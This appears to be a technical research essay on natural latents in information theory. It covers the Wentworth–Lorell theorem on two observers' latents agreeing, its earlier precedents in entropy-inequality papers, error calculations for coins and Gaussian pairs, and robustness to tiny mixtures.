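Tail-measurability is weaker than redundancy over a given pair of halves. If only the odd-numbered questions test ability and pupils guess the answers to the rest, the latent is tail-measurable, but the even-numbered answers carry no information about it. However, a tail-measurable latent is always redundant over some division. The first block can contain enough questions to estimate the ability fairly well. The ability can still be estimated from the remaining questions, so a second block can estimate it more accurately, a third more accurately still, and so on. If X1 contains the odd-numbered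 blocks and X2 the even-numbered blocks, each half determines the ability exactly. The answers are also independent given the ability, so the latent of Ellis and Junker is an exact natural latent over this division.

With it, infinite data gives exact natural latents without exchangeability. This still assumes that one number explains all the answers and that every question measures that number in the same direction.

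### What natural latents drop, and at what price

Natural latents need neither a parameter nor a long run of similar observations. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a system evolves randomly over time, but one part of its state almost never changes while the rest is quickly scrambled. A bead that rattles around inside one of two compartments and very rarely crosses between them would behave this way. Its positions now and a minute later are nearly independent given the compartment, and either position reveals the compartment.

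They also drop the parameter that Fisher started from. The online post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes a die's bias as the smallest summary of all the information in the first 1,000 rolls that is relevant to the second 1,000. This is the definition of S1 with the second batch of rolls in place of θ. The bias is then a result of the analysis, as it was for de Finetti.

De Finetti's theorem gives a latent for every infinite exchangeable sequence, and every pair of finite variables has a minimal sufficient statistic. Natural latents don't require exchangeability, but without it, one with small errors may not exist, as the noisy copy shows, so each case has to be checked.

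With finite data, even de Finetti's latent is not exactly natural. Suppose Alice and Bob each see 1,000 flips of the same coin, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. Their batches share about 3.9 bits of information, all of it about the bias. The number of heads in Alice's batch is an exact mediator, but Bob has about 6.1 bits of uncertainty about it. If the latent is instead whether Alice's batch has more heads than tails, Bob's uncertainty is only 0.058 bits by Wentworth and Lorell's calculation, but the latent leaves about 2.9 of the 3.9 shared bits unexplained. The bias itself is also an exact mediator, but its stochastic redundancy errors stay at about half a bit each however long the batches are, because doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by the same factor. These errors are zero when both batches are infinite but don't approach zero as finite batches grow, so de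 Finetti's exact result doesn't provide an error bound for finite data.

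## The theorem that two observers' latents must agree

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem does come with an error bound for finite data. It concerns two latents over the same observables, which may belong to different people. If one of them, Λ, is a mediator and the other, Λ′, is a redundant latent, then Λ determines Λ′. When the conditions hold only approximately, the version for two observables is

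H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2)

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ. The right side adds the mediation error of Λ to the two deterministic redundancy errors of Λ′.

The exact case can be proved without algebra. Suppose Bob describes a gas with an unfamiliar variable Λ that makes two chunks independent, and let Λ′ be the temperature. Each chunk reveals the temperature, so the readings from the two chunks always match. The readings are also independent given Λ, because the chunks are. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so each value of Λ allows only one temperature.

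### A short proof

The approximate version follows from the chain rule. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ according to what X1 reveals:

H(Λ′|Λ) = H(Λ′|X1,Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ)

Extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty, so H(Λ′|X1,Λ) is at most H(Λ′|X1). To bound the mutual information, put X2 alongside Λ′, which cannot reduce it, and apply the chain rule again:

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2,Λ)

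Here I(X1;X2|Λ) is the mediation error, and I(Λ′;X1|X2,Λ) is at most H(Λ′|X2). Adding the pieces gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams instead. They start from the mediation diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 and apply the dangly bit lemma twice to attach one copy of Λ′ to X1 and another to X2. Each attachment adds the corresponding redundancy error. Λ then mediates between the two copies of Λ′, and the error of that mediation is H(Λ′|Λ).

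With more than two observables, the argument still needs copies on only two of them, so one can pick the pair with the smallest errors. Wentworth and Lorell say of their example with 1,000 die rolls that the proven error bound grows with the number of observables. This bound does not grow with that number, and single rolls are a problem only because their redundancy is poor.

The table compares the bound with the true value in five cases, in bits. The first four use the noisy copy.

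| Mediator Λ | Redundant latent Λ′ | Mediation error of Λ | Redundancy errors of Λ′ | Bound | True H(Λ′\|Λ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X2 | X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Wyner's hidden bit | X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.298 |
| X1 | Wyner's hidden bit | 0 | 0.298 and 0.298 | 0.596 | 0.298 |
| A constant | X1 | 0.531 | 0 and 0.469 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A constant, for two independent fair coins | The pair of coins | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

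Three of the five cases reach the bound exactly, so nobody can improve it by putting a smaller coefficient on any of its terms.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

Because a natural latent is redundant, the theorem implies that every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Because it is also a mediator, it determines every other redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Two exact natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label their values.

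If two latents are both approximately natural, knowing one leaves a bounded uncertainty about the other. When X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy with a one percent chance of replacement, both are natural latents to within 0.045 bits, and knowing one leaves 0.045 bits of uncertainty about the other. In the noisy copy, the remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits out of a possible 1, so X1 and X2 are "approximately the same latent" only in a very weak sense.

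### A thousand coin flips, twice

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times, computes the median, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The median of a batch is its majority result, heads or tails. Carol starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias. Λ is the bias, Λ′ is the majority result in the first batch, and X1 and X2 are the batches.

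The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. X1 determines its own majority. X2 leaves the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority mentioned earlier, which Wentworth and Lorell compute by summing over all pairs of head counts. They check this with a rough estimate. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so about 6% of the possible biases are close enough to one half to leave the majority in doubt. Each of those contributes up to 1 bit.

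They state the theorem with a single tolerance for both redundancy conditions, so their calculation counts the 0.058 twice and gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. They leave tracking the two errors separately as an exercise. Doing so lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of the errors is zero.

The true value is lower still. By a normal approximation to the head counts, someone who knows the bias has about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The proof overestimates this when it replaces H(Λ′|X2,Λ) with H(Λ′|X2). The bias is more informative about the majority than 1,000 flips are, and this step loses the extra information. Even so, all three figures are small next to the majority's 1 bit of entropy, so the bound is informative here.

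### What Alice can guarantee

Alice wants her latent ΛA to be a function of Bob's latent ΛB, whichever mediator Bob uses. If ΛA is redundant as well as a mediator, we can apply the theorem with ΛB as the mediator and ΛA as the redundant latent. The uncertainty left in ΛA once ΛB is known is then at most Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors, regardless of her mediation error.

The converse holds because X1 and X2 are themselves always exact mediators. A guarantee that covers every mediator Bob could use must cover these two, so Alice's latent must be a function of each, which is redundancy. Likewise, if the uncertainty in Alice's latent given Bob's is at most ε for every exact mediator Bob could use, then both her redundancy errors are at most ε. The largest uncertainty that an exact mediator can leave is therefore between the larger of her redundancy errors and their sum.

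The converse has to assume that Alice's latent mediates. A constant is a function of anything Bob could have, and it explains nothing.

It also depends on Alice knowing nothing else about Bob. In the noisy copy, suppose Alice's latent is X1, and she learns that Bob also treats X1 as the original, so his latent is a function of X1. The only function of X1 that mediates is X1 itself, up to relabeling, so Alice can be certain of translation even though her latent has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by calling their conditions the most general ones "absent further constraints".

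Each model specifies how its own latent depends on the observables, but neither specifies how the two latents depend on each other. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical models of the noisy copy, both with Wyner's hidden bit as the latent. If the two hidden bits are the same bit, Bob's bit determines Alice's. If they are drawn independently given the coins, they differ one time in eighteen, and Bob's bit leaves 0.310 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The theorem bounds this uncertainty at 0.596 bits for every way of relating the two latents, because each term on the right side involves only one latent and the observables.

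In a March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell worked with stochastic natural latents, so they had to add a condition that the two latents are independent given the observables. Alice can always meet this condition by redrawing her latent's value from its distribution given the data, using fresh random bits. Even then, they could conclude only that her latent is a stochastic function of Bob's, so it could still include a coin flip that Bob cannot know. Deterministic redundancy removes the extra condition and rules out such coin flips, but it places a stricter requirement on Alice's latent.

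### What the theorem assumes about Bob

The theorems aren't always robust to error in the assumption that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, but one of the paper's own tools gives a partial repair. Suppose Bob's latent is an exact mediator under his probabilities PB. Import it into Alice's model by keeping the probability of each of its values given the observations. By factorization transfer, its mediation error under Alice's probabilities PA is at most D(PA‖PB), so

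H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ D(PA‖PB) + H(ΛA|X1) + H(ΛA|X2)

where Alice's probabilities determine all the entropies. The divergence is the average number of extra bits that Bob's predictions cost on data from Alice's model.

This can be a demanding standard, because a rare event can carry a lot of information. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 10,000 random bits. Bob thinks they are independent, and his latent is a constant. Alice thinks that one time in a thousand X2 is a copy of X1, and her latent is the shared string in those cases and a blank otherwise. Either string leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about her latent, so it is very nearly redundant. No event differs in probability by more than 0.001 between the two models. Yet her latent has 10.01 bits of entropy, and Bob's constant provides no information about it. The divergence D(PA‖PB) is 9.99 bits, which accounts for almost all of that entropy. In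 the other direction, D(PB‖PA) is only 0.0014 bits. So whether the theorem is robust to small disagreements depends on how one measures them.

Alice and Bob must also agree on a way to divide the world into X1 and X2. Suppose the data are four bits, consisting of two thermometer readings that are always equal and two unrelated coin flips. Alice puts one reading and one flip in each part, so the reading is an exact natural latent. Bob puts both readings in one part and both flips in the other. His two parts are independent, so a constant is an exact mediator for him, but Alice's latent is not a function of a constant. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they need an agreed division, and they need it for only two parts of the world. The agents can disagree about everything else.

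The remaining assumption is that Bob's latent explains all the dependence between X1 and X2. Someone who predicts X2 directly from X1, with no hidden variable, has no mediator unless we count X1 itself. If we do, the theorem holds, but the result is weak. For example, temperature is a function of the complete microscopic state of a chunk of gas, whether or not Bob has ever thought about temperature. ΛB stands for all of Bob's latents together, and the function that extracts ΛA from them may be extremely complicated. (Condensation, a theory with a more general agreement theorem, handles whole collections of latents.) If Bob's latent is also natural, this objection mostly disappears, because each latent then nearly determines the other. Otherwise the theorem guarantees only that Alice's concept can be extracted from Bob's latents, and Bob may not have the concept himself. Wentworth and Lorell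 acknowledge this when they promise translatability "in principle" and leave the agents to match words to latents.

### The inequality before natural latents

If Λ is a constant, the theorem's bound becomes

H(W) ≤ H(W|X1) + H(W|X2) + I(X1;X2)

for any variable W. Two people whose observations share few bits can't both know much about the same thing. Conditioning every term on Λ gives back the theorem's bound, with the small improvement that Λ also appears in the two redundancy errors.

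Both forms are old. Makarychev, Makarychev and colleagues (2002), in *A New Class of Non-Shannon-Type Inequalities for Entropies*, prove the conditional form in an appendix, in about five lines. They credit it to Hammer, Romashchenko and colleagues (2000), in *Inequalities for Shannon Entropy and Kolmogorov Complexity*, a paper whose preliminary version dates from a 1997 conference. In the body of their own paper they then drop the extra conditioning, which leaves

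H(w|x) ≤ H(w|u) + H(w|v) + I(u;v|x)

With w as Λ′, x as Λ, and u and v as the observables, this is Wentworth and Lorell's bound, with the same terms and coefficients. It was published 23 years before their paper. It is also slightly sharper than the form with a single tolerance because it keeps the two redundancy errors separate, as the reader does in the exercise about Carol's coin.

In the 2002 paper, Makarychev and colleagues used the bound to prove new inequalities about entropy. Until the late 1990s, every known inequality followed from the rule that conditional mutual information is never negative. Zhen Zhang and Raymond Yeung then found exceptions, and the 2002 paper added infinitely many more. One of its proofs takes a variable w that u and v each determine, and applies the bound to each of any number of further variables x1, x2 and so on. In the language of natural latents, w is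 Alice's redundant latent, each further variable is a different Bob's latent, and each Bob's uncertainty about w is at most his mediation error. A second proof uses long lists of independent draws and allows w to have nonzero redundancy errors, so the paper uses the approximate version of the bound too.

Hammer and colleagues proved that the same linear inequalities hold for entropy and for Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The bound therefore has a counterpart for individual strings that is correct up to a logarithmic term and requires no probability distribution.

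### Two rival mediators

*Conditionally independent random variables*, by Makarychev and Makarychev (2005), is a closer precedent. They wanted a simpler proof of Gács and Körner's theorem that correlated data usually have no common part. They describe the unconditional inequality as already "well-known". Their method, which they credit to Andrei Romashchenko, is to find two mediators for the same pair that are independent of each other.

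Two fair coins that disagree 37.5% of the time show how it works. There are two independent fair bits, M and N, such that the coins are independent given M and also independent given N. Each coin copies M with an error rate of 25%, and it copies N with the same error rate. Now let W be anything one can nearly compute from either coin. Since M mediates exactly,

H(W|M) ≤ H(W|X1) + H(W|X2)

and the same holds for N. But M and N share no information, so W can't be a substantial part of both. The unconditional inequality, applied to M and N, gives H(W) ≤ 2H(W|X1) + 2H(W|X2). If W is exactly redundant, it must be a constant. The same limit, with the same factor of 2, applies to any number of independent tosses, because the lists of M and N values are independent mediators for the lists of coins.

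Less noisy coins need more steps because the two mediators are then dependent. A further pair of mediators explains their dependence, and so on until a pair is independent. Each step doubles the factor. The noisy copy needs at least two steps, since with W = X1 the factor must be at least 1/0.469, or 2.13. Makarychev and Makarychev prove that this procedure ends for every pair whose graph of possible values has one component.

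The displayed inequality is the translation bound for an exact mediator, with redundancy errors allowed. Makarychev and Makarychev use it to show that W must be small by picking convenient mediators, while Wentworth and Lorell start from a W that isn't small and conclude that every mediator must contain it.

The same coins show why Alice and Bob need redundancy at all. One might expect two complete explanations of a dependence to overlap by at least as much information as the observables share. For latents that leave some dependence unexplained, the corresponding statement is

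I(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + I(X1;X2|N) + I(M;N)

This is the Ingleton inequality, which comes from the theory of vector spaces and does not hold for all random variables. The two coins violate it because they have 0.046 bits of mutual information and are independent given either M or N, while M and N are independent of each other. A redundant latent W rules this out, because applying the bound to M and then to N shows that I(M;N) is at least H(W) minus both the two mediation errors and twice the sum of W's redundancy errors.

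Researchers are still working out how far such statements hold under small errors. *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (Matveev and Romashchenko, 2025) studies cases where certain conditional mutual informations are small but not zero, and the Ingleton inequality still holds up to controlled error terms. Its main tool is a lemma that "materializes" part of the mutual information between two variables.

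### An old bound and a newer question

The bound is correct, but it isn't new. Its proof takes a few lines and uses standard ingredients, and researchers in a neighboring field were already using the inequality by 2002. Wentworth and Lorell describe their theorems as robust to approximation, and this inequality provides that robustness for the "if" direction.

The translation theorem differs in that it also has an "only if" direction, which the older papers had little reason to look for. As Razenshteyn recounts, this line of research began with the question of whether the mutual information of two messages can be presented as a third message that is easy to extract from either. Gács and Körner found a pair for which this is impossible, and Andrei Muchnik and Romashchenko found many more among individual strings. Proving such a result requires clever mediators, like M and N. X1 is useless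 here, since putting it in place of M gives only the trivial H(W|X1) ≤ H(W|X1) + H(W|X2). X1 and X2 are the mediators that make the converse work, but they become interesting only once someone asks what Alice can guarantee about a Bob she has never met.

The proof of the converse is as short as that of the bound, so the credit here is more for the question than for the mathematics. Part of the question also has a precedent in Lehmann and Scheffé's minimal sufficient statistic, which comes with a guarantee that covers all alternatives. Their alternatives are functions of the data, whereas Bob's latent can be any mediator, including one with its own noise. Exact natural latents are much rarer than minimal sufficient statistics because the guarantee has to cover this wider range of alternatives.

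## How small the errors can be

The bound on Alice's uncertainty is a sum of errors, so it is informative only if all of those errors are small for some latent over her two observables, X1 and X2. Whether such a latent exists depends on their joint distribution.

### The sum rule

For any latent over any pair of variables, the two stochastic redundancy errors satisfy

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

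This is the identity that earlier connected Wyner's common information with redundancy, rearranged to put the errors on the left. The proof uses the chain rule twice. Splitting the information that both observables carry about Λ gives

I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X2)

Splitting the information that Λ and X1 together carry about X2, in both possible orders, gives

I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

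Solving the second equation for I(Λ;X2|X1) and adding the first cancels I(Λ;X2) and leaves the sum rule.

Solving Wyner's relaxed problem for a given mediation error therefore gives the smallest total redundancy error. The larger of the two redundancy errors is at least half that total. This lower bound falls as we allow more mediation error, so the lowest level that all three errors can reach together is where the bound equals the mediation error. By Yu's formula, the bit that matches both coins at once 85% of the time reaches this level for the noisy copy, so no latent over that pair can have all three errors below 0.090 bits, about a sixth of the coins' mutual information.

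The 2026 series of posts that includes *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* derived the sum rule for natural latents and used it to connect the trade-off between the errors with Wyner's measure. Its author remarked that nobody seemed to have made this connection before, which is probably true of writing on natural latents but not of information theory. In the introduction to their 2012 paper, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran express Wyner's common information as the mutual information plus the smallest total redundancy error of an exact mediator. The full sum rule appears later in the paper, where they use it to convert the information that two assisted observers agree on into the dependence that their agreed result leaves unexplained. The 2026 posts added the application to shared concepts and the calculations for Gaussian variables.

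### Gaussian pairs

Karakasis and Saad describe two microphones that record the same speaker, each with its own background noise. The voice explains all the dependence between the recordings, but neither recording determines it exactly. If the voice and the noises are Gaussian, we can calculate how far the voice is from being a natural latent, and whether any other latent comes closer.

Let X1 and X2 be Gaussian with variance 1 and a positive correlation ρ below 1, which rules out an exact common part. Their mutual information is ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)), and their Wyner common information is

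C(X1;X2) = ½ log₂ ( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

Others had already found this value of C when Sula and Gastpar solved the relaxed problem. The hard part was to prove that no latent of any kind does better than a Gaussian one. Their best latent Λ is a standard normal variable that generates the observables as

X1 = √s Λ + √(1 − s) N1

X2 = √s Λ + √(1 − s) N2

where N1 and N2 are standard normal noises with correlation r, and s = (ρ − r)/(1 − r) makes the total correlation come out as ρ. The number r is the correlation that remains between X1 and X2 for someone who knows Λ. It can be anything from 0, where Λ is an exact mediator, to ρ, where Λ is irrelevant.

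This latent carries ½ log₂ [ (1 + ρ)(1 − r) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + r)) ] bits about the pair. Most of the factors cancel when we put this into the sum rule, and the total redundancy error is log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)). The two observables play the same role, so each accounts for half:

redundancy error for each observer = ½ log₂ ( (1 + ρ) / (1 + r) )

mediation error = ½ log₂ ( 1 / (1 − r²) )

As r goes from 0 to ρ, these two formulas trace the best trade-off that any latent over the pair can achieve, including noisy and non-Gaussian latents.

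At r = 0 the redundancy error is ½ log₂(1 + ρ), which rises toward half a bit as ρ approaches 1. The error grows as the recordings become more alike because the best exact mediator becomes more detailed as the noise shrinks. One recording gives an estimate of Λ with an error variance of 1 − ρ, and adding the other divides that variance by 1 + ρ. When ρ is close to 1, the second recording nearly halves the variance, and halving the variance of a Gaussian quantity provides exactly half a bit of information, however small the variance was.

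Allowing some unexplained dependence helps. All three errors are equal when r = ρ/(1 + ρ), and their common value is then

½ log₂ ( (1 + ρ)² / (1 + 2ρ) )

This also rises with ρ, toward ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits. The table gives all quantities in bits.

| Correlation ρ | Mutual information | Wyner common information | Redundancy error of the best exact mediator, per observer | Lowest level for all three errors |
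| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.792 | 0.292 | 0.085 |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 2.124 | 0.463 | 0.183 |
| 0.99 | 2.826 | 3.818 | 0.496 | 0.205 |
| 0.9999 | 6.144 | 7.144 | 0.500 | 0.207 |

When the two recordings have a correlation of 0.5, any latent that explains all their dependence has a redundancy error for each observer that is larger than their mutual information. The pair has approximate natural latents only in the trivial sense that a constant counts as one.

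The trade-off between the two errors varies greatly along the curve. Near exact mediation, allowing a small mediation error reduces the redundancy error by much more, because the redundancy error falls in proportion to r while the mediation error grows only in proportion to r². At ρ = 0.9, a mediation error of 0.068 bits reduces the redundancy error from 0.463 to 0.274 bits. At the other end, where the latent explains almost nothing, the mediation error can initially fall by 2ρ/(1 − ρ) bits for each bit of redundancy error added, a rate of 18 to 1 at ρ = 0.9.

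Sula and Gastpar also solve the case where X1 and X2 are lists of Gaussian measurements. A change of coordinates turns the lists into separate pairs, each with its own correlation, and the permitted mediation error must be divided among them. The best latent leaves the same correlation r in every pair that started above r, and ignores the pairs that started below it. If the correlations are 0.99, 0.9 and 0.3 and r is 0.5, the latent describes the first two pairs and ignores the third. It leaves 0.48 of the 4.09 shared bits unexplained, and its redundancy errors are 0.37 bits each.

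All these redundancy errors are stochastic. The deterministic errors are infinite, because Λ is continuous here and its remaining entropy is infinite for an observer who can't determine it exactly. The bound in the theorem about Alice and Bob uses deterministic errors, so it gives no guarantee for this latent.

### The bias of a coin

A coin with an unknown bias leads to the same half bit, because adding Bob's flips to Alice's would double her data and halve the variance of her estimate. The table gives the values in bits when every bias is equally likely beforehand.

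| Flips each | Information the batches share | Redundancy error of the bias, per observer | Error as a share of the shared information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 52% |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.86 | 0.50 | 6% |

A balanced latent does better here too. If we add random noise about as large as the sampling error of one batch to the true bias, the resulting latent has all three errors near 0.21 bits for long batches.

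Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be "an approximate natural latent over the rolls", preferably with the rolls in two batches of 500, but they attach no numbers to this example. A die has five free probabilities, since the sixth follows from the others, and each adds about half a bit to each stochastic redundancy error, for a total of about 2.5 bits per error. With a uniform prior over the face probabilities, the two batches share about 13 bits. The bias is an approximate natural latent if "approximate" means that the errors are a modest fraction of what the batches share. The errors do not vanish as the number of rolls grows.

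The Carol's coin example avoids the problem because it uses the bias only as the mediator and the majority result as the redundant latent.

The half bit comes from having a continuous quantity to estimate. Suppose Alice and Bob know that the coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, with each equally likely. Given 1,000 flips, the uncertainty about which coin it is averages less than a billionth of a bit. The batches are still independent given the type of coin, so the type is a deterministic natural latent with almost no error. For latents that take a few well-separated values, as an animal's species may do more than its weight, the errors shrink exponentially as data accumulate.

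### Many observables

Each new observable must also reveal the latent, and the latent must also explain that observable's dependence on the rest. Adding observables therefore cannot reduce the errors.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* gives the total of the deterministic redundancy errors over n observables as n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ). If Λ is a function of the observables, combining this with the mediation error gives a sum rule for any number of them:

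Σ H(Λ|Xi) = (n − 1) H(Λ) − T + (mediation error)

Here T = Σ H(Xi) − H(X1,...,Xn) is the total dependence among the observables. With two observables, it equals their mutual information. For latents of a fixed entropy, reducing either error also reduces the other, so the only trade-off is in the choice of entropy.

Adding a third observable to two that have an exact natural latent can leave the three with none. Karakasis and Saad give an example due to Liu, Xu and Chen. In its simplest form, A, B and C are independent fair bits, and the observables are X1 = (A, B), X2 = (B, C) and X3 = (C, A). Any two observables share one bit, which is an exact natural latent over them. No bit appears in all three, so any latent that each observable determines is constant. Explaining all the dependence requires A, B and C together, and each observable leaves one of those bits unknown. Wyner's common information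 is 1 bit for any two of the observables and 3 bits for all three. It never decreases when we add a variable, whereas the Gács–Körner common information never increases, so the gap between them never narrows.

Some of the difficulty depends on which form of redundancy one asks for. Wentworth and Lorell's early posts used a weak form, in which all the observables but one have to reveal the latent. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* adopts the strong form, in which any single observable has to be enough. For 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, the two forms give very different errors, in bits:

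| Division of the 1,000 flips | Strong redundancy error | Weak redundancy error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 single flips | 4.10 | 0.0007 |
| 10 batches of 100 | 1.64 | 0.076 |
| 2 batches of 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Grouping observables can't increase the mediation error, because the latent no longer has to explain dependence inside a group. It can't increase the strong redundancy errors either, because each group contains at least as much information about the latent as any of its members. Weak redundancy errors can increase, because leaving out a group removes more data than leaving out one flip. With two groups, the strong and weak forms are the same, and neither gets below half a bit.

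The choice of grouping also changes which latent is natural. In the example with three bits, if one observer sees X1 and another sees both X2 and X3, the pair (A, B) is an exact natural latent over the two groups. If X1 is grouped with X2 instead, the natural latent is (C, A), so the division Alice and Bob agree on has to include the grouping.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* includes a numerical test with 24 measurements of one standard normal quantity, each with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The true quantity has a strong redundancy error of 2.14 bits and a weak one of 0.03 bits. Putting the measurements into two groups of 12 would reduce the strong error to 0.49 bits. The test also computes a latent from the measurements alone, by replacing each one with a fresh draw from its distribution given the other 23. This resampled latent does almost as well as the true quantity,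 with a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a strong redundancy error of 2.13 bits.

A theorem in the same post makes the resampled latent useful. If any latent over three or more observables has mediation error ε₁ and strong redundancy error ε₂, then the resampled latent has a strong redundancy error of at most 9ε₁ + 7ε₂. A large error for the resampled latent therefore shows that no latent can make both errors small. In the test, no latent can have both errors below 2.13/16, or 0.133 bits. The Gaussian curve gives a slightly better limit from just two of the measurements. Their correlation is 0.8, so the larger error must be at least 0.159 bits, and adding the other 22 measurements cannot lower this. The constants 9 and 7 therefore don't make the theorem useless, at least in this case.

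### Half a bit of how much?

The half-bit error never vanishes, but it may still be unimportant if the observers share much more information than that. It concerns only the finest detail of the latent. If one thermometer reading determines a temperature to within a thousandth of a degree, a second reading of the same quality improves this to about 0.7 thousandths. Alice and Bob will agree on every digit that matters to them, and the error becomes a smaller fraction of the information they share as their instruments improve. This is the best defense of calling such a latent natural, and it seems right for quantities like temperature.

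The relative error falls slowly, though, because the information that two batches of coin flips share grows by only half a bit each time the batches double in length. For the redundancy error of the bias to fall to 1% of the shared information, Alice and Bob would each need about 6 × 10³⁰ flips. If they observe a thousand independent quantities with the same precision, the shared information and the error both grow a thousandfold, so the relative error stays the same. It falls only if they observe each quantity more precisely.

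Some concepts also have no precise reading. In the online discussion of the 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell, a commenter pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine even approximately. No division of the sensor data into groups can make such a latent redundant.

### Tiny mixtures

Even negligible errors aren't enough if Alice and Bob make slightly different predictions. A June 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, gives the standard counterexample. A channel takes in a million random bits, X1, and outputs a million bits, X2. Alice is nearly certain that the channel copies its input, while Bob is nearly certain that it's broken and outputs unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

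Alice can use X1 as her latent. In her model it is an exact mediator, and someone who sees X2 can guess it so reliably that the redundancy error is about a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, which in his model is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are natural to a greater accuracy than anyone could hope for in practice, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Longer strings make the gap in size between the latents arbitrarily large relative to the divergence.

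This doesn't contradict the continuity theorem for the region of tension. The theorem measures the distance between distributions by total variation, which is at most 1. Alice expects X1 and X2 to match and Bob expects them not to, so the distance between their distributions is almost 1. At that distance the theorem allows the errors to change by about a million bits, so it gives no useful bound here.

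The continuity theorem explains the first half of the counterexample. Alice's distribution is within 2⁻⁵⁰ of one in which the channel always copies, and Bob's is equally close to one in which it never does. The always-copy and never-copy distributions both have exact natural latents, so the theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob each have a latent with errors of around a billionth of a bit, which matches the post's result.

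The counterexample also shows how much the earlier repair for different predictions depended on exact mediation in Bob's own model. Bob's constant has a mediation error of a billionth of a bit in his model, but a million bits in Alice's. If Bob instead uses a latent that equals the string when the channel copies and is blank when it doesn't, the latent mediates exactly in his model and almost always reveals X1 in Alice's.

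That latent is also a good one for both of them. Whatever probability someone gives to the copying hypothesis, the latent is an exact mediator and its redundancy errors are at most about 1 bit, because you can't tell from either string alone whether the channel works. One bit is very little compared with a million. A follow-up from August 2024, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, has a related theorem. If a latent stays natural as the weights in a mixture of distributions change, it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture.

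The June post considers several responses of its own. One is to drop KL divergence as the measure of closeness, though the post favors keeping it because it fits with thermodynamics. Another is to require latents that survive updates, with the resampled latent as the candidate. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but what each value implies about the strings differs by only about 100 bits on average. A July addendum extends this to a general bound for resampled latents, but the bound includes the number of variables as a factor, and the post calls it mediocre.

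Some commenters doubted that anything needed fixing. One argued that a short message can rightly overturn someone's whole picture of a system, as when a single experiment settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. The commenter also suggested that people with two incompatible hypotheses keep a separate set of concepts for each and assign probabilities to the hypotheses, which is roughly what the latent with the blank does. This is a reasonable account of how Alice and Bob could avoid the mismatch, but it is an extra requirement on their latents that mediation and redundancy with tiny errors don't enforce.

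## From noisy latents to deterministic ones

The theorem about Alice and Bob needs a latent with small deterministic redundancy errors. The best latents for coin flips are noisy, and only their stochastic errors are small. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that one can always strip out the noise at a bounded price. Write S(Λ) for the total of a latent's errors with stochastic redundancy, and D(Γ) for the total with deterministic redundancy:

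S(Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)

D(Γ) = I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2)

The conjecture is that one number C works for every pair of variables with finitely many values. Whatever latent Λ someone proposes, some function Γ of X1 and X2 satisfies

D(Γ) ≤ C · S(Λ)

This result is the strongest candidate for a new theorem in the theory of natural latents. Lorell's August 2026 proof is computer-checked and has a very large C.

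The inequality would let Alice replace a noisy latent Λ with Γ and lose little. Because Λ is nearly a mediator and Γ is nearly redundant, the bound on translation gives H(Γ|Λ) ≤ (1 + C) S(Λ), so her old latent nearly determines the new one. The chain rule also gives

I(Λ;X1,X2|Γ) ≤ I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(X1;X2|Γ) ≤ (1 + C) S(Λ)

so Γ keeps almost everything that Λ revealed about the observables. Any mediator Bob has then determines Γ to within C · S(Λ) plus his own mediation error.

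### Where to cut

If S(Λ) is zero, Γ is the label of the connected component in the graph of possible pairs, because the probabilities of Λ can't change along any edge. When the errors are small but not zero, the probabilities can change slightly along each edge, and these changes can add up along a path. Noise also usually connects the whole graph, which makes the label a constant.

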